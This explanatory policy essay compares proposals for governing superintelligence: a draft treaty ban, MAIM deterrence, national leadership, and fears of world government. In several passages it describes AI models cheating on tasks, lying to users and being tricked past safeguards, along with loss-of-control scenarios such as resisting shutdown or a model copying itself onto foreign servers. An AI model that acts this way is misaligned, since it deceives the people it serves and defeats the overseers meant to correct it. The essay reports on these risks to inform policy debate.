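The argument begins with how companies train AI. An automated process adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model does well on its training tasks. Researchers can sometimes link particular patterns in the weights to particular inputs, but they don't understand most of how the model works. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said people understand perhaps three per cent of what happens inside AI models. Developers can therefore reward good behaviour, but they can't write a goal into a model or check which goal the training produced. A model could pass every test because it shares its developers' aims or because passing serves some different aim.

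Companies also want AI that can work on long projects alone, so they train models to pursue goals persistently. The result could be a very capable system pursuing a goal that nobody chose. Few such goals would include keeping humans alive. Scher and colleagues think a superintelligence might kill people deliberately to stop them from building a rival, or kill them as a side effect of something else it was doing.

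Developers of superintelligence couldn't deal with hidden faults by learning from accidents, as engineers usually do, because a system able to overpower every government would leave nobody in a position to fix it. The hardest alignment problems may also appear only once systems are this capable. An intelligence explosion might leave only months or a few years between human-level AI and AI far beyond that level. The draft treaty therefore aims to stop progress before AI can automate AI research.

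As evidence, Scher and colleagues point to easier problems that developers haven't solved. Users can still trick models into ignoring their safeguards, and models still cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. The cheating and lying are better evidence, because a tricked model is obeying the wrong person rather than pursuing an aim of its own. Neither failure shows that a far more capable system would try to disempower humanity. Scher and colleagues admit that they don't fully defend their view of alignment, and try only to show that success is "far from guaranteed". Their evidence supports that claim, but not the book's near-certainty.

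### Why it would not matter who came first

These reasons all apply wherever the company is. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, an American laboratory would lose control of one just as a Chinese laboratory would.

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, compares AI with nuclear weapons in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI. He writes that a nuclear weapon is "an instrument rather than an agent" because it can't improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down. The first country to build one gained an advantage because its leaders decided when to use it, which would not be true of an uncontrollable superintelligence. Browne concludes that no state has an interest in anyone developing it, and Miotti adds that this applies even when the developer is the state itself.

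The risk of losing control of superintelligence turns a contest over power into a shared danger. Two governments competing for a weapon each have good reason to keep going, because one side's gain is the other's loss. But if superintelligence would destroy whoever built it first, both are better off stopping, and the remaining problem is whether each can trust the other to stop.

Whether a government should prefer a halt to racing for superintelligence depends on how likely it is to lose control of the system. Suppose a government is certain to win the race. Let p be the probability that it then loses control, W the value it places on winning with control, and C the harm it expects from losing control, with W and C both measured relative to a halt. Racing is better than a halt only if (1 − p) × W is greater than p × C, that is, if p is below W / (W + C). If the government thinks losing control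 would be nine times as bad as winning with control would be good, it should prefer a halt once p exceeds 10 per cent. If it thinks losing control would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. A government that might lose the race has even more reason to prefer a halt that binds everyone.

The "everyone loses" argument works only if leaders believe the risk of doom is substantial, though doom need not be certain. A leader who thinks the risk is close to zero will still see superintelligence as worth pursuing, even if the others don't. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They expect this to change as leaders learn more. That is possible, but it is a prediction about politics, which the technical argument can't support.

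A halt would also have to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

### What the draft treaty contains

The United States and China would lead the coalition, and any other state could join. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would act only by consensus and could add other powerful states later. A Coalition Technical Body would run inspections and propose changes to the rules, and either council member could veto its decisions. The council could choose other coalition members to attend some discussions, but they would have no vote. Scher and colleagues justify this arrangement on the grounds that it reflects who leads in AI. It makes the treaty easier to start,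 but its fairness is harder to defend.

The treaty defines superintelligence as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the treaty bases its working limits on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run.

| Activity | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, with all code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; approved techniques only |
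| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, unless the technical body allows an exception, for example for medical AI |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Owning computing power above that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Only in a declared facility that inspectors monitor |

The upper limit on training computation is deliberately low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 by the middle of 2025. People could keep using those models but could not substantially retrain them. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what AI can do, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it.

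The chip limit follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. Running efficiently, they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would need a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Somebody with a small hidden cluster could therefore train a small model but would need years to train a forbidden one.

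Governments would have 120 days to find all larger clusters and bring them into declared facilities. They would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Owners would keep their chips and could continue running existing models. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards, which is easier because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors used in AI chips. The draft specifies what inspectors would look for, though this doesn't settle whether the rules could be enforced.

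Limits on computing would fail if researchers kept finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10^22 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 today. The treaty would therefore also forbid research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. It would also ban funding, teaching and publishing such work. Inspectors would interview researchers and might place auditors inside some organisations. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal. This is the most illiberal part of the treaty, and Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research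 is "normally a bad idea".

States that refused to join could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, though they could still rent monitored chips in member countries. If credible evidence showed that any state, member or not, was trying to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage that state's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The draft forbids annexation and regime change, and members would agree not to retaliate for justified strikes. A country that never signed would see these terms as an ultimatum. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

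The halt could last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a record of several years of solving problems, experts agree that their methods work, and strong controls on misuse are in place. A globally monitored project would then develop AI cautiously. The treaty has no end date, and amendments need consensus on the council, so either the United States or China alone could keep the halt in place.

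The draft includes a more gradual route to this point. The two countries would begin with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or elections. They would then notify each other of large training runs and test verification methods before accepting any limits.

The draft treaty lets existing models run because in August 2025 they didn't seem able to speed up AI research very much, but that assumption may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues write that once a model can speed up research substantially, governments will also have to control what models do after training, which would be more invasive. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company's new model Astra could be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).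 If he is right, the treaty needs stricter rules by Scher and colleagues' own standard.

### Would fear of concentrated power be enough?

The draft's secondary argument assumes that alignment works. Scher and colleagues expect that a private company, perhaps with government agencies, would then own the first superintelligence, and that "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control it. Few mechanisms would stop those people from making their power permanent. The 1-10 figure is a guess, but it would fit a chief executive, a few close colleagues and some officials.

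If every superintelligence reliably obeyed its owners, this would be the only danger, and rivals would have a much weaker common interest. With p at zero, a government sure of victory would always do better by racing, and each government would want the others to stop while it carried on. A treaty might still be possible, as arms control sometimes is, but every member would be constantly tempted to cheat.

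Almost everybody, including most citizens of the winning country, would still benefit from a halt, since almost nobody would be among the ten. But a halt meant only to prevent concentrated power would need to last only until states had agreed who could direct a superintelligence and who could stop them, not through decades of alignment research. A council of two governments with vetoes is also an odd way to prevent concentrated power, however well others restrained it. Bengio's multilateral laboratories would address this danger more directly because they would change who gives the orders.

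The power argument therefore supports a shorter halt under broader control, and most of this treaty depends on the fear of losing control. Scher and colleagues largely accept this. They write that humanity could probably survive the other dangers, and they mention power concentration only as something leaders "may also wish" to resolve before lifting the halt. If leaders didn't resolve it, the halt could end with the same ten people controlling a safe, obedient superintelligence.

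### The campaigns for a ban

Few campaigners go into this much detail. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched a short statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe, and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the first signatories, along with five Nobel laureates, Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The statement doesn't specify thresholds, inspectors or penalties, which makes such an alliance easier.

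Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* lists more than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers as supporters. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a treaty to limit training computation worldwide, with negotiations to set up an agency to enforce the limit. His less technical June 2026 article asks the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate a "trust but verify" agreement with other countries. Members would respond to violations with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence; he doesn't mention air strikes. He wants the agreement soon because better algorithms and smaller chips may make monitoring impossible within a few years. In September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments not to wait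 for "another warning shot".

Miotti takes hope from nuclear diplomacy, which people also once thought hopeless, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That shows rivals can cooperate, but Scher and colleagues note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world has survived those four exceptions, but a ban on superintelligence would have to work much better because, on the campaigners' own premise, the world might not survive even one superintelligence.

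*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that legislators in the United States and Britain proposed national bans in September 2026. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until a federal regulator has written safety rules. Their bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Sanders argues both that companies are losing control of their technology and that "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide humanity's future.

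The bill shows how hard superintelligence is to define. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, includes any AI that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which is closer to the usual meaning of AGI. A critic argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The MIRI draft largely avoids this problem by counting computation, but that method would also forbid many harmless models.

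The Future of Life Institute's demands of September 2026 don't require a treaty. Under the national licensing that Aguirre wants, companies would have to guarantee before development, and again before release, that their systems were safe and controllable. Countries would close their markets to companies that failed basic safety requirements, much as Macron proposed for the Paris principles. If nobody can control superintelligence, no honest company could give the guarantee, and the licence would work as a ban. But licensing wouldn't stop a laboratory in a country that didn't require it, which is why Scher and colleagues want a treaty.

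### Can an unproven danger justify a halt?

Nobody has built a superintelligence or seen one escape, so the figure of 10 per cent summarises opinions, which differ enormously. In a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The rest gave a lower figure or none. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50 per cent.

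Supporters of a ban answer that they don't need proof. They argue that regulators already limit nuclear industry risks that are hundreds of times less likely than a superintelligence catastrophe and would kill far fewer people. And if the only conclusive evidence were a superintelligence out of control, it would come too late to act on. This is a good reply to anyone who wants certainty before acting.

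Uncertainty about alignment doesn't show that this draft treaty is the right precaution. A 10 per cent risk justifies a halt only if the halt removes more risk than it adds. Bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country, for instance, could start the kind of war that arms control is meant to prevent. The uncertainty is a good argument for the treaty's early stages, which impose few burdens and could begin while the evidence improves. The case for the later stages depends more on how large the danger is.

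In a response to the 2025 statement, reported by the Marketing AI Institute, the policy analyst Dean Ball asks how anyone could prove that superintelligence is safe without building it first. He expects a ban to end in an official institution that builds it, which would create a new concentration of power. Scher and colleagues would look for evidence in the record of alignment research, and researchers could gather some of that evidence on weaker models. But they also believe that the hardest problems appear only in very capable systems. The more firmly they believe this, the less any safe experiment could reassure them and the harder it is to say when the halt should end. Their conditions for ending it include a globally monitored development project, which is similar to what Ball predicted.

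### What a halt would cost

Superintelligence might speed up medicine, science and education, as Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) acknowledges in its introduction to an interview with Malo Bourgon of MIRI. Supporters of a ban reply that most of these benefits can wait. The draft treaty would keep existing models in use and allow specialised AI for medicine and transport, and Aguirre also wants controllable tools that help cure diseases. But the treaty would end almost all progress in general-purpose AI, and specialised tools might not make up for that loss. People who died during the halt would also miss the benefits it delayed.

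About 60 million people die each year. On the very generous assumption that superintelligence would end all death on the day it arrived, each year of delay would therefore mean about 60 million preventable deaths. A 10 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, or about 13 years of ordinary deaths. By this rough calculation, which counts only people alive today, a halt that removed the whole risk would save lives on balance if it lasted less than 13 years. Including future generations, or a realistic delay before new medicine reached patients, would justify a much longer halt. Under the original assumptions, a 1 per cent risk would justify a halt of little more than a year.

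Some people who share the fear of losing control would rather slow the development of superintelligence than ban it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 six researchers, including Thomas Larsen and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed spreading it over many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of a single year. This would give up fewer benefits than a ban and still leave time to work on safety. But someone would have to judge, at each stage, whether the next step is safe. Scher and colleagues think nobody can judge that reliably, and they accept that a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially and still be too short.

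## The case for national leadership and deterrence

Anyone who proposes a halt has to explain what happens if one government signs and then cheats. People who favour national leadership think this question is decisive. They believe the worst concentration of power would result from a hostile state reaching superintelligence first. They expect a global body to hold back the countries that obey it but do little about the country they fear.

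Supporters of national leadership argue that if superintelligence brings a decisive strategic advantage, a government that breaks an agreement could come to dominate those that keep it. Secret projects would also be harder to detect in a police state, which can silence the journalists, courts and unhappy employees who help to expose them in a democracy. And a global body would need the hostile state as a member, probably with a veto. Under the MIRI draft treaty, for instance, China could block the inspectors' decisions, including any against itself.

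Supporters of this view disagree about what to do instead. Some want democracies to build a lead and keep it. Others expect rivals to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that comes too close to superintelligence.

### A lead for the democracies

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known early version of the first argument in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected automated AI research to compress decades of military progress into a few years. A lead of a year or two could then be as decisive as the technological gap in the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition destroyed much of Iraq's army with few losses. A dictator with that lead could dominate other countries and police his own with machines that would obey every order.

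Aschenbrenner thought a safety treaty was fanciful because governments alarmed enough to sign one would also understand how much the winner of the AI race stood to gain, and because breaking out of the treaty would be too easy. He wanted the United States and its allies to get well ahead, then set the terms of an international arrangement in which other countries would receive the peaceful benefits of AI if they accepted safety rules. Nuclear powers made a similar offer with civilian reactors.

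Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a more guarded case in January 2026. *The Adolescence of Technology* defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to do anything a person can do working remotely. Euronews (2026) reports that Amodei fears the world could split into autocratic spheres, each using such AI to watch and repress its people. The AI could read billions of conversations and find pockets of disloyalty before they grew. Amodei names China's government as the main concern because it combines AI ability, autocratic rule and an existing surveillance system. His preferred remedy is to control sales of the advanced chips used to train AI, which, unlike a treaty, doesn't need Beijing's consent.

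Repression at home doesn't by itself make a government dangerous abroad, and Amodei concedes that Chinese citizens are the most likely victims of Chinese surveillance. A better reason to fear a Chinese lead is that nobody can be sure what a state will do once no other state can stop it. But an observer in Beijing has the same reason to fear an American lead. The case for a democratic lead therefore also depends on the claim that voters, courts and legislatures would continue to restrain the leading country's government after it had advanced AI.

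Amodei lists democracies and AI companies among those who might abuse powerful AI. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he would let democracies use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He particularly worries about swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and AI that advises on strategy. He finds the weapons and the strategic advice harder to judge than surveillance and propaganda, and his main concern about them is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button".

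These limits are sensible, but they are promises the leading country would make to itself. A government that broke them would already have the tools to resist anyone who objected. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the argument, because Anthropic has a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, as The Decoder notes. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and his call to restrict chip sales should be judged on its merits.

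### American policy and the White House accord

The Trump administration is blunter about wanting a lead in AI. In the foreword to *Winning the Race*, America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The administration objects to global governance partly because of who would shape it. In the plan, it complains that international bodies have promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct that conflict with American values, and that Chinese companies have tried to influence standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It prefers to export American AI to allies, tighten controls on chips and counter Chinese influence inside existing bodies.

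Those complaints are stronger reasons to distrust an institution with a broad remit than one with a narrow job, such as checking the size of training runs. The administration's more basic objection is strategic, because a country that expects to win gains little from a rule that slows it down. The administration still sees risks in AI, and the same plan calls for research into how AI systems work and how to control them, and for government tests of frontier models for national security risks.

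On 29 September 2026, six days after his science adviser had rejected new global structures at the Security Council, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies accepted four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into other systems.
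2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties, although it leaves room for later laws. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

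Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This is the accord's main weakness. Outside audits could catch faults, but a company that ignored its auditor would face no penalty. The fourth layer, oversight by a board committee, is also weaker at some companies. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so the committee there would be overseeing someone who can replace its members.

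All four layers are about whether the models behave. None limits who may give a model orders, so the accord does nothing about concentration of power. It also gives foreign governments no information, and it would do little to calm a rival that already fears an American lead.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The second version of the argument begins with that frightened rival. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, set it out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that any great power would threaten to wreck another's AI project rather than let it turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

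A state could escalate from covert operations that spoil a rival's training runs to open cyberattacks, and finally to bombing data centres. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that all of this is feasible today. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could protect itself against these attacks, but only by diverting time and money from its research.

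Rivals would have a motive whether or not the leading state could control its superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even that state's allies to worry.

The threat works only if a state knows when a rival is getting close. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose watching for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. Satellites can easily show where a large data centre is and roughly how much power it uses. But they can't show whether the chips are being used to design a new model or to answer customers' questions, so a state would also need spies, stolen documents or inspectors.

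### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can still devastate the other after being attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja treat the comparison as a teaching aid and accept that the two arrangements work differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What it should prevent | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through superintelligence |
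| When the other side acts | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the other side does | Devastates the attacker | Disables the project |
| How long it has to last | As long as the weapons exist | Some years, until states can verify something more stable |

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, argues that nuclear deterrence depends on conditions that MAIM lacks, such as a clear red line. Everyone knows when a nuclear attack has happened. Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that a state could reliably retaliate or always tell who had sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't need reliable retaliation or attribution, because a state acts before the danger arrives instead of avenging an attack. They compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

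The reply about retaliation is fair, but the Iranian comparison makes MAIM look safer than it is. Iran had no nuclear weapons to use in retaliation against the United States. China, Russia and the United States all have them, so an attack by one on another's data centres could lead to nuclear retaliation.

A more basic criticism is that the penalty is too small to deter. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, point out that a state whose project is sabotaged loses the project, which it would also lose by stopping voluntarily.

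A simple calculation shows when the threat of sabotage would deter a government from bidding to win. Let W be the value the government places on winning, q the probability that rivals stop its project, S the harm that sabotage does to the government, and K the cost of protecting the project, with W, S and K measured relative to giving up the bid. The bid is worthwhile only if (1 − q) × W is greater than q × S + K. If W is 100 and q is 90 per cent, the left side is 10. If sabotage leaves the government no worse off than giving up would, S is zero, and the bid is worthwhile if protection costs less than 10. If protection costs nothing, S must exceed about 11 to deter the bid.

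A country whose data centre was bombed would probably lose a good deal besides its chance at superintelligence, because the strike would destroy chips it needs for ordinary AI as well. Deterrence would then work fairly well against a government that has a lot to lose and places only moderate value on superintelligence, but badly against leaders who would accept almost any loss to get it. Those leaders are also the most likely to try.

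Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a state facing a robust response would press on regardless. Even if it did, they argue, the threat of that response would be useful because it would push the state towards less dangerous methods than a recursion, force it to spend money on defence, and reveal how determined it was. These are real benefits, but they would only slow a bid for dominance, not prevent it.

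### An example of a detected project

Suppose country A is nine months ahead of country B in AI development, and both have nuclear weapons. B's spies learn that a hundred thousand copies of the newest model now design, run and judge the experiments at A's main laboratory without researchers' approval. B's analysts expect superintelligence in about eight months, but their estimates range from two months to three years.

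B could wait for better information, but the project might become harder to stop. Instead, B privately tells A what it knows and demands that A put humans back in charge and admit inspectors. A might agree, especially if some of its officials fear losing control. But B also alerts A to the presence of a spy in the laboratory.

A replies that a committee of scientists reviews all the results every Friday, so the research isn't fully autonomous. B thinks the committee approves whatever it gets. The two governments have never agreed how much human involvement keeps a project from counting as fully autonomous. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* tests MAIM against standard conditions for deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to penalize crossing it, and finds that the current proposal falls short.

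Hendrycks and Khoja respond that deterrence can work without precise limits. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where that limit lies. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a vague threshold such as "AGI" would be useless, and want governments to clarify their limits in continuing talks. That is reasonable for talks that begin years earlier, but in the example A and B are trying to define autonomy during a crisis.

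B now corrupts one of A's training runs, and A loses three weeks. If A's engineers blame a software fault, B has delayed A, but A has learned nothing from the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja maintain that sabotage can deter even when nobody knows who did it, yet they also want early attacks to show a rival that it has crossed a line, which an anonymous attack can hardly do. If A traces the attack to B, A may back down or move the work to a second site with no outside connections.

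Suppose it moves the work to a second site, and B hears only a rumour of the move. Bombing the first site might start a war without stopping the project. Even if the rumour were false, B might attack out of fear. Rehman and colleagues warn of such premature attacks, and the policy scholar Jason Ross Arnold warns that poor visibility combined with sudden advances is dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of ballistic attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

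B could also run out of time. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI treaty, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a government to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. If B's central estimate of eight months is right, it has time to negotiate and try limited sabotage, but with only two months it may have to choose between bombing and doing nothing. An earlier red line would give more warning, but it would also cover more ordinary research and cause more disputes.

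Hendrycks and Khoja generally reply that these objections apply to any race to superintelligence. They argue that frightened states would consider sabotage even if no one had named the strategy, and that agreed steps would make their behaviour easier to predict. They are largely right about the danger, but they also want international norms to become more accepting of sabotage, which could make attacks more likely in doubtful cases. Wildeford and Delaney question whether either the United States or China could achieve dominance, since the two are probably only months apart and that gap may be too small to exploit. If it is, an attack meant to prevent domination might start a war over a threat that did not exist.

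### Loss of control inside the leading country

A lead could help with safety. Aschenbrenner argued that a country two years ahead would have time to slow down and deal with alignment problems, whereas one two months ahead would not. But slowing down shrinks the lead, and Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause would eliminate the US lead in about six months.

By September 2026, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about that summer and that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He still warned that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that disaster has a fixed probability. He argues that whether people lose control depends on how carefully developers train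 a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five parts of Amodei's proposed legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. This goes much further than the White House accord. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The case for a careful leader also assumes that careful work is enough, which supporters of a ban doubt.

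MAIM puts outside pressure on the leading country, whose government might respond to the threat of a rival's missiles even if it ignored its own safety researchers. It also targets fully automated AI research, which Hendrycks and Khoja consider a plausible way to lose control. Amodei's speed limit covers almost the same activity, so a domestic law imposing it could reassure rivals as well as protect the public, provided those rivals could check that companies obeyed it.

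But deterrence wouldn't help much with accidents below the red line. For example, a model that copied itself onto rented servers in a dozen countries would survive the bombing of the laboratory that made it. Solving alignment wouldn't make the leading country safe from attack either, because its rivals would have more reason to fear a superintelligence that did whatever its owners wanted, even though a rogue AI would be less likely.

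Neither national leadership nor deterrence protects people well from their own government. Two police states could deter each other from building superintelligence while each used weaker AI to control its own citizens. A lead for democracies would at least keep the strongest systems under governments that voters can remove, as long as elections work.

### Does deterrence need an agreement?

Hendrycks and Khoja say that basic forms of MAIM need no new treaty, because states can already spy on one another and prepare attacks. More stable forms would include verification and enforcement, such as tracking chip locations and AI-assisted inspection of data centres. They expect mutual vulnerability to push governments towards such arrangements, since few would accept a halt without a way to detect and stop cheating.

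The example suggests that A and B would need at least some understanding before the crisis. They would have to agree on what counts as autonomous research, how to deliver a warning, and which attacks are limited enough not to start a war. The United States and the Soviet Union reached a comparable understanding in 1972, when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It restricted missile defences because each side's safety depended partly on the other remaining vulnerable. MAIM would similarly discourage states from hardening their AI projects too heavily.

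That request conflicts with the first version of the argument. A country trying to stay ahead wants to keep spies and saboteurs out of its laboratories, while MAIM works only if they can get in. American policy firmly favors keeping the lead. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, and a nervous government in Beijing might read Trump's promise of "unchallenged" dominance that way.

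Deterrence and a ban are more alike than their supporters' disagreements suggest, because the MIRI draft also allows sabotage and air strikes as a last resort. The main difference is that treaty members would first agree on rules and gather evidence together, whereas under the basic form of MAIM each state would decide alone whether a rival had gone too far. That leaves the decision with the few states able to carry out an attack, while a country such as Barbados would have no say but would share the consequences of a wrong decision.

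## The case that central oversight is itself a danger

An international body could stop individual states from deciding for themselves whether to sabotage a rival's data centre. But a body able to overrule the United States or China would need great power of its own, and some critics fear that power more than they fear AI. They argue that the body could become tyrannical, police speech, protect the companies that already lead, or leave everyone relying on a few defences that might fail together.

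### Tyranny without an outside world

The economist Bryan Caplan made the argument about tyranny in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He asks why the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century, which killed more than 100 million civilians, didn't last longer. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, while the regimes of Stalin and Mao softened because later leaders no longer wanted to do what was needed to keep them going. Popular revolt wasn't the reason, since Stalin and Mao ruled until they died and were very secure even as millions starved.

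Caplan thinks these leaders lost faith mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut off contact, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it would stop learning from foreigners and fall behind rivals who might overthrow it. Officials in a totalitarian world government would have no other country to compare it with, and it could stagnate for centuries without anyone overtaking it. In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, the legal scholar Ilya Somin adds that people harmed by such a government couldn't move away from it.

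Caplan worries less about better surveillance than about technology that would keep doubters out of the leadership, such as brain scans that reveal what officials really think. Advanced AI might make this simpler, since a ruler could replace officials who have doubts with obedient software.

Caplan puts the chance that a totalitarian world government emerges within a thousand years, and then lasts for at least another thousand, at 5 per cent. His figure drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one. He admits that these are guesses, but they give a rough idea of how much good an AI authority would have to do. If the authority made a single world government four percentage points more likely, in a world that would otherwise have kept all its countries, it would add about one percentage point to the risk of lasting tyranny.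 Someone who considers that outcome as bad as extinction should want the authority only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than one point. Scher and colleagues, who start from a 10 per cent risk, could easily accept that condition, but someone who puts the risk from rogue AI at 0.1 per cent could not, because even eliminating that risk would be too small a benefit.

The argument is weakest on how an AI agency would turn into a world government. Caplan describes how this could happen with an environmental agency. States tire of negotiating one problem at a time, sign a general treaty, put economic pressure on those who stay out, and end up with an agency that runs much of their domestic policy. He claims only that this would make world government substantially more likely. An AI agency that decided who could own more than 16 advanced chips, as in the MIRI draft, would be some way along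 this path, while one that only collected incident reports would hardly have started.

A world government could also emerge because nobody supervised AI. As Caplan notes, Nick Bostrom suggested in a 2006 paper that a breakthrough in a technology such as AI might let one country or bloc subjugate the rest. Caplan replied that modern communications would stop the leader from keeping its monopoly long enough to do so. The small gap between American and Chinese developers somewhat supports his reply. But if an intelligence explosion can turn a lead of a few months into a decisive strategic advantage, Caplan's fear of a single government becomes a reason to supervise AI development.

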